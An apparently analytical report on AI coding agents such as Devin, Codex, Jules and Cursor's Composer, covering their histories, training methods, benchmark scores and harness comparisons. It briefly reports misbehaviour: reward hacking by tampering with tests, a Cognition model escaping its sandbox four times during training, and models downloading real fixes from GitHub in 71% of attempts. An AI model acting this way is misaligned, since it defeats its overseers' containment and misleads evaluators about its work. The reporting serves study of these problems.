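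Any startup could study the code of Gemini CLI, like that of Codex CLI, but Antigravity includes a harness that runs on Google's servers, where outsiders can't read it. Google may have made the change for purely practical reasons, such as making it easier to coordinate many agents. If it also wanted to keep the design from competitors, it must have thought the harness was worth protecting, contrary to Cherny's view that all the secret sauce was in the model.

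### Which features Devin had first

The table compares Devin as Cognition presented it in March 2024 with the Codex cloud agent and Jules as they were in May 2025.

| | Devin at launch | Codex cloud agent | Jules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | Remote sandbox with a shell, editor and browser | Container on OpenAI's servers | Virtual machine in Google's cloud |
| Network access | Yes, including web browsing | Only during setup; optional from 3 June 2025 | Not specified at launch |
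| Plan approval | Not described; user could correct it during the task | Not required; user could ask for a plan | User sees the plan first and can change it |
| Output | Code, running programs, published websites | Code changes or a pull request | Code changes or a pull request |
| Parallel tasks | Not advertised | About 60 an hour | Yes |
| Price | None published; later from $500 a month | Included in ChatGPT Pro ($200 a month) and business plans | Free, five tasks a day |
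| Model | Not disclosed | codex-1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| First public access | Waitlist from 12 March 2024; general release 10 December 2024 | 16 May 2025 | Public beta, 19–20 May 2025 |

Devin gave its agent a remote computer and let it work there unattended before Codex or Jules did. It could also browse the web, and users could correct it during a task, which Codex did not allow at launch. Users could assign Devin work through Slack from December 2024. Months later, when Sequoia Capital interviewed the Codex team, Wang still described Slack as a place where people might use Codex in future.

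Sweep was turning issues into pull requests in 2023, before Devin did. The labs also had some ideas of their own. Codex cited its own test output, which Wang said he had seen few other tools do, and Jules routinely produced a plan that the user could edit.

Cognition announced Devin 14 months before the Codex cloud agent launched, but had sold it to the general public for only five months by then. At that point Devin cost from $20 a month plus usage, while individuals needed the $200 Pro plan to use Codex, as Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI Codex*. Devin's price advantage for individuals lasted only until 3 June, when OpenAI extended Codex to its own $20 plan.

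Swyx gave the same website job to Codex and several alternatives, and Codex finished it in one attempt. He names Devin among the competitors he had in mind but does not report how each one did, so the test doesn't show which agent completed more tasks. A useful comparison would have needed dozens of tasks and a count of successes for each product.

### Did the labs copy Devin?

There is no direct evidence that OpenAI or Google copied Devin. No former employee has said that either product was modeled on Devin, and neither company credits it. There is also no proof that they arrived at the design independently.

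The engineer's essay gives the most detailed history of Codex. OpenAI decided in November 2024 to launch a coding agent the following year, and had three or four internal prototypes before it settled on one product. The essay contrasts Codex with Cursor and Claude Code but does not mention Devin, which was the closest match. It explains the design by comparing the agent to a colleague who receives a message, works for a while and comes back with a pull request.

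Embiricos said that staff first let reasoning models use a terminal, then worried about what a model might do to the files on someone's computer. They also wanted larger models to work for longer without asking permission. He said that giving the agent its own computer solved both problems. Ma had come to a similar view before he was hired, because he disliked waiting for a local agent and wanted to run up to ten at once.

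Josh Woodward, the head of Google Labs, said Jules grew out of the idea of giving an agent the tasks people did not want to do, according to VentureBeat's *Google's Jules aims to out-code Codex*. *Lessons learned building Jules, Google's first external coding agent*, a talk description by a Google engineer, Hassen, implies by its title that Google had already built coding agents for its own staff. It does not say when, so those agents may have come before or after Devin.

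These accounts make it believable that the labs would have built cloud agents without Cognition, but they all come from people with a reason to present the work as their own. OpenAI's team very likely knew about Devin, because OpenAI had given Cognition early access to o1 in 2024 and Cognition had published the results. Devin had been famous for eight months when OpenAI set its goal, and it could have persuaded OpenAI that people wanted such a product even if nobody copied its details.

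Design documents or dated prototypes would help settle the question. If Google had an internal agent that worked unattended in a virtual machine before March 2024, then Google, at least, did not get the idea from Devin. If the first plans for Codex described Devin as the product to match, the case that OpenAI copied Devin would be strong.

Cognition had a 14-month head start with this form of product, but OpenAI reproduced it quickly. According to the essay, about 17 people built the Codex cloud agent in seven weeks, counting from the first lines of code. OpenAI already had a strong model, container systems and training teams, so a company starting from nothing would have needed longer.

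## Coding models trained by Cognition and Cursor

OpenAI built codex-1 on o3, a model it already had. Cognition and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, had no frontier model of their own, so they trained open-weight models further. Their 2026 models are mostly based on Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. By late 2026, some of the startups' models scored close to those of the frontier labs on some tests. It is hard to tell how much of this performance comes from the startups' own training, because the scores also reflect what the base models could already do.

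### How a startup trains a coding model

Anysphere trained Composer 2, its March 2026 coding model, in two phases. In the first, it continued the pretraining of Kimi K2.5, training the model to predict the next token in data that emphasized code. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower prediction error in this phase led to better results in the second.

The next phase, as with codex-1, was reinforcement learning, in which tests or other automatic checks score each attempt at a task. Suppose a model made eight attempts at fixing the scikit-learn bug that Devin fixed, and three passed the tests. Training would make the choices in those three more likely and those in the other five less likely. If all eight had passed, or all had failed, the model would have learnt little. Cognition therefore filters out tasks with a weak learning signal, as Pan, Baronio and colleagues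 (2026) explain in *SWE-1.7*. It also hardens tasks against reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without solving the problem, for example by tampering with the tests.

Cognition also penalized its SWE-2 model for the cost of each attempt. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives the reward as R = S − λₑC, where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, C is the cost of the attempt, and λₑ is the penalty at effort setting e. With a penalty of 0.05 per dollar, a success that cost $2 would earn 0.9 and one that cost $10 would earn 0.5. Cognition based each penalty on how much the base model gained from extra spending at that setting, which let it train every setting in a single run. Moonshot, by contrast, had trained separate versions of Kimi K3 for each combination of subject area and effort setting, then merged them.

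Long training runs can stall when the model stops trying new approaches. Pan and colleagues trace part of this problem to very unlikely tokens. Suppose a model gives two sensible next tokens probabilities of 60% and 39%, and a bad one 1%. If it picks the bad token and the attempt fails, the update raises the scores of the other two, but it raises the 60% token's score more. The model then favours its first choice more strongly, even though the attempt didn't test that choice. Cognition reduced the problem by excluding the least likely tokens from sampling.

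Owning a product helps with this kind of training. Anysphere trained Composer 2 in a close imitation of the real Cursor environment, with the kind of tools it would have when customers used it. OpenAI had the same advantage with codex-1.

Users can also report problems that don't show up in test scores. Cognition's SWE-1.7 explored a codebase very thoroughly before editing, which raised its scores, but users complained that it explored too much on simple tasks. In the median run at medium effort, SWE-2 started editing after 18 steps, compared with 48 for SWE-1.7, and still scored higher.

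### Cognition's models up to SWE-1.6

Cognition's first project of this kind was narrow. Kevin-32B wrote CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors, and Cognition began with 32 H200 processors and a small team, according to ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents* (2026). Kernels are convenient for training because a computer can check their output and measure their speed. Cognition gave the model feedback between attempts and left its earlier reasoning out of the prompt, which would otherwise have kept growing. The model therefore learnt to improve its code over several turns, but it did not have to navigate a large codebase.

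Cognition then trained SWE-grep to search code. It claimed that SWE-grep matched frontier models at finding relevant code and took about a tenth of the time.

Cognition released SWE-1.5 on 29 October 2025 as its attempt at a model that could do all of a coding agent's work. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025) describes it as having hundreds of billions of parameters and coding performance near the state of the art. Cognition started from an open-source model that it did not name. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, said the model was its own GLM.

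SWE-1.6 gives some idea of what more reinforcement learning could add, because it used the same pretrained model as SWE-1.5. Cognition now had the infrastructure for about a hundred times as much computing power. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a preview version scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. The preview also tended to overthink and to check its own work too often. Cognition released the finished model on 7 April.

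Two months later Cognition published its FrontierCode benchmark, in which a solution scores zero if it has any fault that a maintainer would consider a hard stop. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a full set of 150 tasks and a "Main" set of the 100 hardest. By that summer SWE-1.6, the successor to SWE-1.5, was far behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the Main set of version 1.1, scoring 9.4% to GPT-5.5's 43.0%.

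A smaller experiment suggests that a startup's model can look better in the company's own tests than elsewhere partly because those tests resemble its training data. Cognition and the company Applied Compute trained a model called SWE-check to find bugs and measured it by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that drops when a model misses bugs or reports ones that do not exist. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports that training closed the model's 0.09 gap to Claude Opus 4.6 on tests similar to the training data, but only narrowed the gap from 0.49 to 0.29 on different tests. That explanation would also fit Devin's record in late 2024, when it did far better on Cognition's internal benchmark than on Answer.AI's tasks.

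### How much came from the base model

Cognition changed base models for its next two releases and this time named the bases. It built SWE-1.7, released in July 2026, on Kimi K2.7, and SWE-2, released in September, on Kimi K3. Moonshot had already trained both bases extensively with reinforcement learning. Cognition published each base's scores alongside those of its own model, which it had not done for Devin in 2024.

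| Test | Kimi K2.7 | SWE-1.7 | Gain | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 30.1% | 42.3% | 12.2 | 44.2% | 50.0% | 5.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7% | 81.5% | 8.8 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.5% | 77.8% | 4.3 | Not given | Not given | – |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Not given | 37.7% | – | 68.5% | 73.0% | 4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Not given | 7.6% | – | 21.5% | 27.3% | 5.8 |

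A gain of five points on 100 tasks could partly be chance, but Cognition's training raised the score in every comparison the table allows. Cognition measured these scores itself, but FrontierCode is the only benchmark of its own. The others are outside benchmarks, such as Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks.

The table also shows how quickly a startup can lose such a gain. Kimi K3, without any training by Cognition, beat SWE-1.7 on all four tests in Cognition's September comparison, scoring 68.5% to 37.7% on DeepSWE. Cognition added K3 to Devin, and its *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin* reports that K3 was also ahead on the full FrontierCode set, by 58.2 to 54.6. Moonshot had overtaken SWE-1.7 within about two months, with a model that Cognition's competitors could use too.

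The best evidence for Cognition's own contribution is SWE-2.1, from November 2026, because Cognition again started from Kimi K3 and used only reinforcement learning. SWE-2.1 scored 50.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, up from 24.2% for SWE-2. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) attributes the improvement to longer, more stable training and a wider range of tasks, including science and cybersecurity. K3 scored 21.5% on version 4 of the benchmark, which has the same tasks but slightly different scoring, so Cognition's training seems to have more than doubled the base model's score on a benchmark that Cognition does not own.

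Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 did even better on that test, scoring 59.7%. If K3.1 is a further-trained K3, as the name suggests, Moonshot improved the same starting model more than Cognition did on that test. But SWE-2.1 beat K3.1 on the other four coding tests in the table, including SWE Marathon, where it led by 54.9 to 38.8. Cognition had become good at post-training by this point, and its results weren't due only to Moonshot's work.

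However, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon beat SWE-2.1 on all five coding tests, and GPT-6.2 Sol beat it on four. The scores may reflect the harnesses as well as the models, since a chart in the same post lists Devin CLI, Claude Code, Codex and other companies' harnesses.

SWE-2.1 also got much better at finding and exploiting security flaws. Cognition had set up a test that had the model try to escape its sandbox and alerted researchers if it succeeded. During training, the model found new ways out four times, even though Cognition had already searched the sandbox for weaknesses.

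### Composer 2 and its undisclosed base

Anysphere released its first Composer model with Cursor 2.0 in October 2025. Sacra's *Cursor builds Composer for fast coding* reports that the company described the model as four times faster than similarly intelligent models. That description doesn't include which models the company compared or how it measured their intelligence.

Anysphere launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming a base model. Soon afterwards, a user found a model identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5. Anysphere then admitted it had built on Kimi, and said the base accounted for about a quarter of the compute used for the final model, with the rest coming from its own training.

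In a statement of 20 March quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated the Cursor team and said it was proud to see Kimi "provide the foundation". It added that Cursor was using the model through Fireworks AI as part of an authorized commercial partnership. Cursor's customers, however, had not known whose model they were using. Anysphere later named Kimi K2.5 in its account of the training.

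The one-quarter figure measures Moonshot's share of the computing power, not its contribution to the model's ability. Moonshot's training provided the general knowledge of language and code that the later training relied on. Reinforcement learning needs such a base, because a model that can't solve any of its practice tasks has no successes to learn from. Rush's finding that better pretraining improves the results of reinforcement learning also suggests that a good base continues to help in the later phase. Still, the other three quarters show that Anysphere ran a serious training programme and did not just rename Kimi.

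The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes CursorBench, Anysphere's own benchmark, as a test of real-world software engineering. Anysphere reported a score of 61.3 for Composer 2, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and GPT-5.4 at 63.9. The benchmark is useful to Cursor users, who may care most about how a model performs in Cursor. It is weaker evidence that Composer 2 was a frontier model or that Anysphere had caught up with Anthropic, because Anysphere chose the tasks and trained Composer 2 in an imitation of Cursor, where the labs' models had not been trained to the same extent.

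### The Coding Agent Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has run an independent comparison called the Coding Agent Index since May 2026. Each entry is a model in a particular harness and effort setting, such as Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort in Claude Code. The index is the average score on three benchmarks. The agent tries each task three times, and an attempt scores zero if it runs out of time or the agent cheats, for example by finding a published solution.

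The first version combined hard tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and questions about codebases from SWE-Atlas. Artificial Analysis' *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026) reports these results from that version.

| Agent | Index | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7, maximum effort | 66 | $4.10 | Not given |
| Codex, GPT-5.5, highest effort | 65 | $4.82 | Not given |
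| Cursor, Composer 2.5 Fast | 62 | $0.44 | 6.7 minutes |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 standard | 62 | $0.07 | 9.3 minutes |
| Cursor, Composer 2 | 48 | Not given | Not given |

Composer 2, which had looked like a frontier model on CursorBench, scored 14 points lower than its successor. Artificial Analysis says it was unclear from past releases whether Composer was among the leading models.

Composer 2.5 came third of all the agents tested. It had the same Kimi K2.5 base as Composer 2, so the improvement probably came mostly from Anysphere's training, though changes to Cursor's harness may have helped. Anysphere said its own training now accounted for about 85% of the total compute. If it counted the base model's compute the same way both times, the compute it spent on its own training nearly doubled between the two versions. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI,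 points out that Anysphere still hasn't disclosed the data it used.

The index also included GPT-5.5 at medium effort in Cursor's command-line harness. Composer 2.5 came third, so Anysphere's model scored at least as high as OpenAI's in the same harness. However, Anysphere had trained Composer 2.5 for that harness, and GPT-5.5 was not at its highest effort. Composer 2.5 can't be tested in a lab's harness because Anysphere offers it only in Cursor.

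Most of the 14-point gain came from the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, where Composer's score rose from 12% to 47%. Its scores on the other two benchmarks rose by two and three points. Artificial Analysis dropped the SWE-Bench Pro tasks from the index a month later. In Cognition's tests that summer, Composer 2.5 scored 25.6% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, behind the unmodified Kimi K2.7 at 30.1% and Opus 4.7 at 38.5%. Cognition competes with Cursor, but its result is a reason to doubt that Composer 2.5 was within a few points of the labs' models on every kind of work.

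Artificial Analysis has since replaced or changed all three parts of the index, so a score from May says nothing about an agent's current position. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, version 2.1, from November 2026, gives equal weight to these tests:

- FrontierCode 2.0, with 132 private tasks in which the agent changes a real open-source project. An attempt with no blocking fault scores between 70% and 100%, depending on its quality.
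- Terminal-Bench 4.1, with 66 command-line tasks in areas such as security and scientific computing.
- SWE-Atlas, with 124 questions about how a codebase works. An answer must meet every criterion to count.

Cognition's own November results cover all three tests, so they give a rough idea of where its latest model would stand. The last column below is a simple average of Cognition's figures. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself and chooses its own AI judge, so its official scores will differ.

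| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | SWE-Atlas | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.3 | 65.8 | 77.4 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 46.2 | 65.2 | 71.8 | 61.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 43.8 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 55.5 |
| SWE-2.1 | 41.3 | 50.0 | 71.0 | 54.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 | 19.9 | 59.7 | 70.2 | 49.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.9 | 38.8 | 73.4 | 47.0 |
| SWE-2 | 24.1 | 24.2 | 63.7 | 37.3 |

SWE-2.1 comes close to GPT-6.2 Sol but is more than nine points behind Opus 5.5. Its position also depends on FrontierCode, without which its average would be 60.5, below Kimi K3.1's 65.0.

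This is awkward because Cognition wrote a third of the test and competes in the ranking. The tasks are private, so other companies can't train on them, and Artificial Analysis runs the test itself. But Pan and colleagues say that Cognition applies its principles of good software engineering both in FrontierCode and in training. Its models may therefore have learnt Cognition's idea of good code, even if they never saw the tasks. Cognition has published results in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models beat its own, so there is no sign that it designed the benchmark to favour its own models.

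A startup that builds on open-weight models also depends on how good the next ones are. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the best open-weight model 12 points behind the best model overall on its broader Intelligence Index. The gap was three points on the previous version of the index, which used different tests.

Anysphere gained access to far more computing power through SpaceX, which bought the company in August 2026. Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* describes Grok 4.5 as the first model the two built together. Their next model, Grok 4.6, scored 48.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol and below SWE-2. It is hard to tell how much each company contributed to these models, because SpaceX had merged with xAI, which was already training frontier models. Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November, though users can still choose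 other companies' models, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

### Speed and price

The case for the startups' models is stronger on speed and price than on success rate, but some of the speed comes from other companies' hardware. SWE-1.5 could generate up to 950 tokens a second, 13 times as many as Claude Sonnet 4.5, because Cognition ran it on Cerebras hardware. OpenAI later used Cerebras hardware for its fast Codex model.

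Generating tokens quickly also does not guarantee finishing a task quickly, since an agent has to wait for tests and may take unnecessary steps. In the May index, Composer 2.5 Fast took 6.7 minutes per task. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 at medium effort took 5.8 minutes but scored slightly lower.

Composer 2.5's advantage on price was much larger. Even the Fast version cost about a tenth as much per task as the two agents ahead of it, and the standard version cost about a sixtieth as much. Medium-effort competitors cost between $1.24 and $2.21. Artificial Analysis calculates these costs from token prices, so they show what a user would pay rather than what Anysphere spends to run the model. Anysphere could be selling Composer at a loss to attract users. Still, a programmer who is content with 62 points instead of 66 could save a lot of money.

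Training a model to take fewer unnecessary steps can also make it cheaper to run. SWE-2 at medium effort took an average of 53 steps on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, compared with 127 for SWE-1.7, and cost 81% less. Cognition says SWE-2 came within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 on this benchmark at 64% lower cost, and within a few points of GPT-6 Astra at a quarter of the cost.

SWE-2's low price is worth less on harder tasks. SWE-2 scored higher than both of those models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but on Terminal-Bench 4, whose tasks are harder, it solved 27.3%, while Fable 5.1 solved 55.8% and Astra 57.9%. A company could save money by using SWE-2 for routine work, but it would still need a lab's model for many of the difficult tasks and would have to identify those tasks in advance.

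## The same model in different harnesses

Until late 2025, the startups' agents did most of their reasoning with the labs' models. If those agents were more capable than the labs' own, the most likely reason was a better harness. Researchers can check this by giving one model the same tasks in several harnesses. In such tests in 2024, the harness made a large difference. In most of the more careful tests of 2026, it affected the cost of a task much more than the chance of success.

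### SWE-agent's score and Devin's

Yang and colleagues released SWE-agent on 2 April 2024, three weeks after Cognition announced Devin. SWE-agent ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which anyone could pay OpenAI to use. It scored 12.29% on SWE-bench, against Devin's 13.86%, according to The Decoder's *Open-source AI agent SWE-agent nips at the heels of Cognition AI*. The paper that followed reports 12.47%, or 286 of the 2,294 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo solved only 1.31% when it had to write a patch in one go, using files chosen by a keyword search.

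Devin's lead of 1.4 points over SWE-agent could easily be due to chance, because Cognition tested Devin on only a sample of the benchmark. Devin solved 79 of 570 tasks. If those tasks were chosen at random, the standard error of its score is √(0.1386 × 0.8614 / 570), or about 1.4 points, which is about the size of the lead. If the two agents were equally good, sampling alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. Devin may still have been a few points better. Cognition published Devin's patches, so the two agents could be compared more precisely on just those 570 tasks.

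The two agents may not have used the same model. SWE-agent was also limited to $4 of model calls per task. A bigger budget would probably not have helped much, because 93% of its successful runs finished before reaching that limit.

Still, the research system SWE-agent had come close to Devin's score with a model that Cognition's customers could have paid to use themselves. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, seven people built SWE-agent in six months, so they must have started well before Devin's launch. *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2025) lists several other research systems that appeared around the same time as Devin. On this benchmark, Cognition was at most a few weeks ahead of research that anyone could download.

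### What the harness added in 2024

Yang and colleagues used SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 self-contained bug fixes, to test which parts of SWE-agent mattered. GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% of the tasks in one attempt with retrieved files, 11.00% when it could run ordinary shell commands in a loop, and 18.00% in SWE-agent. More than half of the improvement came from letting the model run commands in a loop. The other seven points came from SWE-agent's own commands for searching, viewing and editing files. The paper's summary gives this second gain as 10.7 points because it compares SWE-agent, which had a worked example in its prompt, with a shell agent that had none.

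They then changed one feature at a time.

| Change to SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that shows matches one by one | 12.0% |
| File viewer that shows 30 lines at a time | 14.3% |
| File viewer that shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| All earlier output kept in the prompt | 15.0% |

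Three points on 300 tasks is only nine tasks, so the smaller drops could be chance. The edit command clearly helped. Without it, the model had to rewrite whole files or use a shell tool that is awkward for changes of several lines. The search that showed matches one by one did worse than no special search, because the model tended to step through every match until it used up its budget or context window. A similar search tool works well for people in a code editor, so a harness designer could not simply copy what programmers like.

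The harness also changed which model scored higher. With retrieved files and a single attempt, Claude 3 Opus scored 3.79% on the full benchmark and GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.31%. In SWE-agent, which the Princeton group had developed with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus scored 10.46% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.47%.

A few months later a group at the University of Illinois got better results without letting the model choose its steps. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a fixed procedure in three phases. In the first, the model picks suspicious files from a list of the project's files, and a search by meaning adds others. The model then narrows these down to functions, and then to the places that need editing. In the second phase, it writes 40 candidate patches. In the third, the program runs the project's existing tests and a new test that tries to reproduce the bug, discards the patches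 that do worst, and submits the most common of those left.

They compared Agentless with published results on SWE-bench Lite, including several from other harnesses that used the same GPT-4o model.

| Harness with GPT-4o | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 18.33% | $2.53 |
| Moatless | 24.67% | $0.14 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | 30.67% | Not given |
| Agentless | 32.00% | $0.70 |
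| MentatBot (closed source) | 38.00% | Not given |

The spread of almost 20 points is far too large to be chance, so a startup in mid-2024 could have gained a lot from harness work alone, as MentatBot's score suggests. But the best published research harness beat several commercial products, and OpenAI adopted Agentless to show what GPT-4o and o1 could do with real code.

Xia and colleagues argued that the models of the time planned their own work poorly, and that one wrong step could spoil everything after it. Devin's day-long attempt at an impossible task on Railway fits this description. However, Agentless could choose among 40 patches, while SWE-agent submitted the result of one run, so the lack of an agent loop may not be the main reason Agentless did better. Its procedure also works only for changes to existing code, so it could not have set up a server or published a website, as Devin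 did in Cognition's demonstrations.

Cognition's launch of Devin also inspired OpenDevin, an open-source alternative later renamed OpenHands. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 26.67% of SWE-bench Lite, compared with 23.00% for SWE-agent on the same model. Moatless matched OpenHands' score at a cost of $0.17 per task, compared with $1.14 for OpenHands.

As models improved, the Princeton group moved away from the special tools of its first design, SWE-agent. In July 2025 it released mini-SWE-agent, which consists of 100 lines of Python and gives the model a single tool, the shell. It scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified, according to the SWE-bench news page. In 2024, a shell agent of roughly this kind had done much worse than SWE-agent, so comparing mini-SWE-agent with a full product is a good test of whether special tools still help.

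### Reruns as a yardstick

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models, each in mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source agent that also has separate tools for searching and editing files. Six models came from Chinese companies, including two versions each of Qwen and DeepSeek, and the seventh was Claude Opus 5.5.

Language models can behave differently each time they attempt the same task. Scores from ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified can differ by as much as six points, according to earlier research that Liu and Han cite. Most harness comparisons had used only one run per combination of model and harness, so nobody could tell how much of a difference was due to the harness. Liu and Han repeated runs of every model with nothing changed, then compared the differences between harnesses with the differences between these reruns.

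Their tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. One set contained the 45 hardest, which people had estimated would take more than an hour, and the other contained 447 of the rest. They cut the agents off from the internet because, in early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. These are the results for the four models that ran on the larger set.

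| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.1% | 95.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 82.9%, 84.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 78.2% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% | 66.6% |

Where a cell has two numbers, the second is a rerun. Claude Code averaged 0.2 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent across the four models, with a 90% interval from 0.9 points behind to 1.2 points ahead. It was one or two points behind with the Qwen models and about two points ahead with the other two, but none of these differences was statistically significant after Liu and Han corrected for the number of comparisons.

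The DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash results show how a single run can mislead. In the first run, the model's three scores were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a significant difference if that run is considered alone. With both runs combined, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

On the 45 hardest tasks, no harness was consistently best either. Moving a model to another harness changed the outcome of 13% of these tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning it in the same harness. Changing the model changed 26%. Liu and Han also looked for tasks that one harness reliably solved and another didn't. With the two Qwen models, they found 12 cases in which only one of two harnesses solved a task in each of two runs. It was the same harness both times in five cases and a different one in seven. When they compared the two models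 in the same harness, the same model succeeded both times in 10 of 15 such cases.

A lab can train its model for its own harness, which could give Claude Opus 5.5 an advantage in Claude Code. On the larger task set, the model scored about two points higher there than in the other harnesses. On the hard set it did no better, passing 36 or 37 tasks per run in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Any advantage from Anthropic's training was therefore small on these tasks. Removing Claude Code's editing tools, removing its shell, or going back to a release from a year earlier changed the number of hard tasks Claude Opus 5 passed by at most one. Verdent had also found that its advanced tools barely changed its SWE-bench score.

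The benchmark may understate how much a harness can help, because the model may have remembered some of the fixes and so needed little help with them. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 passed about 93% of all the tasks Liu and Han used. If the faulty tasks OpenAI found cannot be solved as written, the highest possible score without remembered fixes would be about 84%.

### Tests on newer and private tasks

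Memorization is much less of a problem in *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026). Arjmandi, who works at the German company evolutionID, used 61 private tasks from the company's own code and 19 programming-contest problems published after the models' training data ended. He ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's agent toolkit and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's, and compared each with the same model in deepagents, a harness that works with models from different companies.

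With Opus, Anthropic's toolkit solved 48.8% of the tasks and deepagents 50.0%. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's toolkit solved 55.6% and deepagents 54.4%. The intervals are wide, and the Opus data would fit a true difference of up to 10 points in favour of deepagents or 7.5 points in favour of Anthropic's toolkit. The result is therefore weaker evidence than Liu and Han's that the harness hardly matters, but it agrees with theirs on tasks the models are unlikely to have seen.

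With Opus, Anthropic's toolkit was 9 points behind on the repository tasks but 23.7 points ahead on the contest problems, a split that the average doesn't show. Arjmandi recommends a new experiment to check this, because he noticed it only after seeing the data and there were few contest problems. His 80 tasks were also not a typical sample. He first ran all 256 of his tasks in the two labs' toolkits, with different models, and kept every task on which they disagreed.

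A larger test used a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI had recommended and later criticized. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) corrected or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642. It tested three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi, another harness with separate tools for reading and editing.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
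| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The task accounted for 32% of the variation between solved and failed attempts, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Almost all the rest, 65%, was variation between attempts at the same task. Because each combination of model and harness tried each task only once, that 65% also includes any tendency of a model or harness to do well on particular tasks.

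The choice of model can matter more than these percentages indicate, because the three models were of similar strength and solved so many tasks that the results varied little. If Dan and colleagues had included a much weaker model, the model's share would have been larger. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark that included more models, Liu and Han report that the scores of twelve models in one harness spanned 16.8 points, while those of one model in five harnesses spanned 4.9. Some of that gap arises because twelve scores will usually spread further than five.

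All of these tasks consist of a single request. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests agents on chains of requests, where each change builds on the code the agent left behind. Four models ran on 58 chains in mini-SWE-agent and in three fuller harnesses, Codex CLI, OpenHands and Pi. None of the fuller harnesses raised any model's success rate above its level in mini-SWE-agent. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, damaged working parts of a project on 36 to 62% of chains in the fuller harnesses, compared with 26% in mini-SWE-agent.

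### Cases where the harness changed the result

The harness did matter for some combinations. On the larger set, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B. The likely cause is a limit on the length of each model reply. When a reply hit the limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. This ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit for OpenCode on the affected tasks, successful attempts rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This is consistent with the limit being the cause, although a gain of this size could still be chance.

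With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode had the best score on the 45 hardest tasks. It passed 27 in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20, an average difference of 14 percentage points. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than two points apart with this model. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, Inkling did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in Pi than in the other harnesses, although GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did fine in Pi.

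A company that sells an agent would want to find and fix problems like OpenCode's reply limit. Cognition's engineers did this kind of work whenever they moved part of Devin to a new model. This work can prevent a loss of several points, but the company has to repeat it for the next model, and competitors can make the same fixes.

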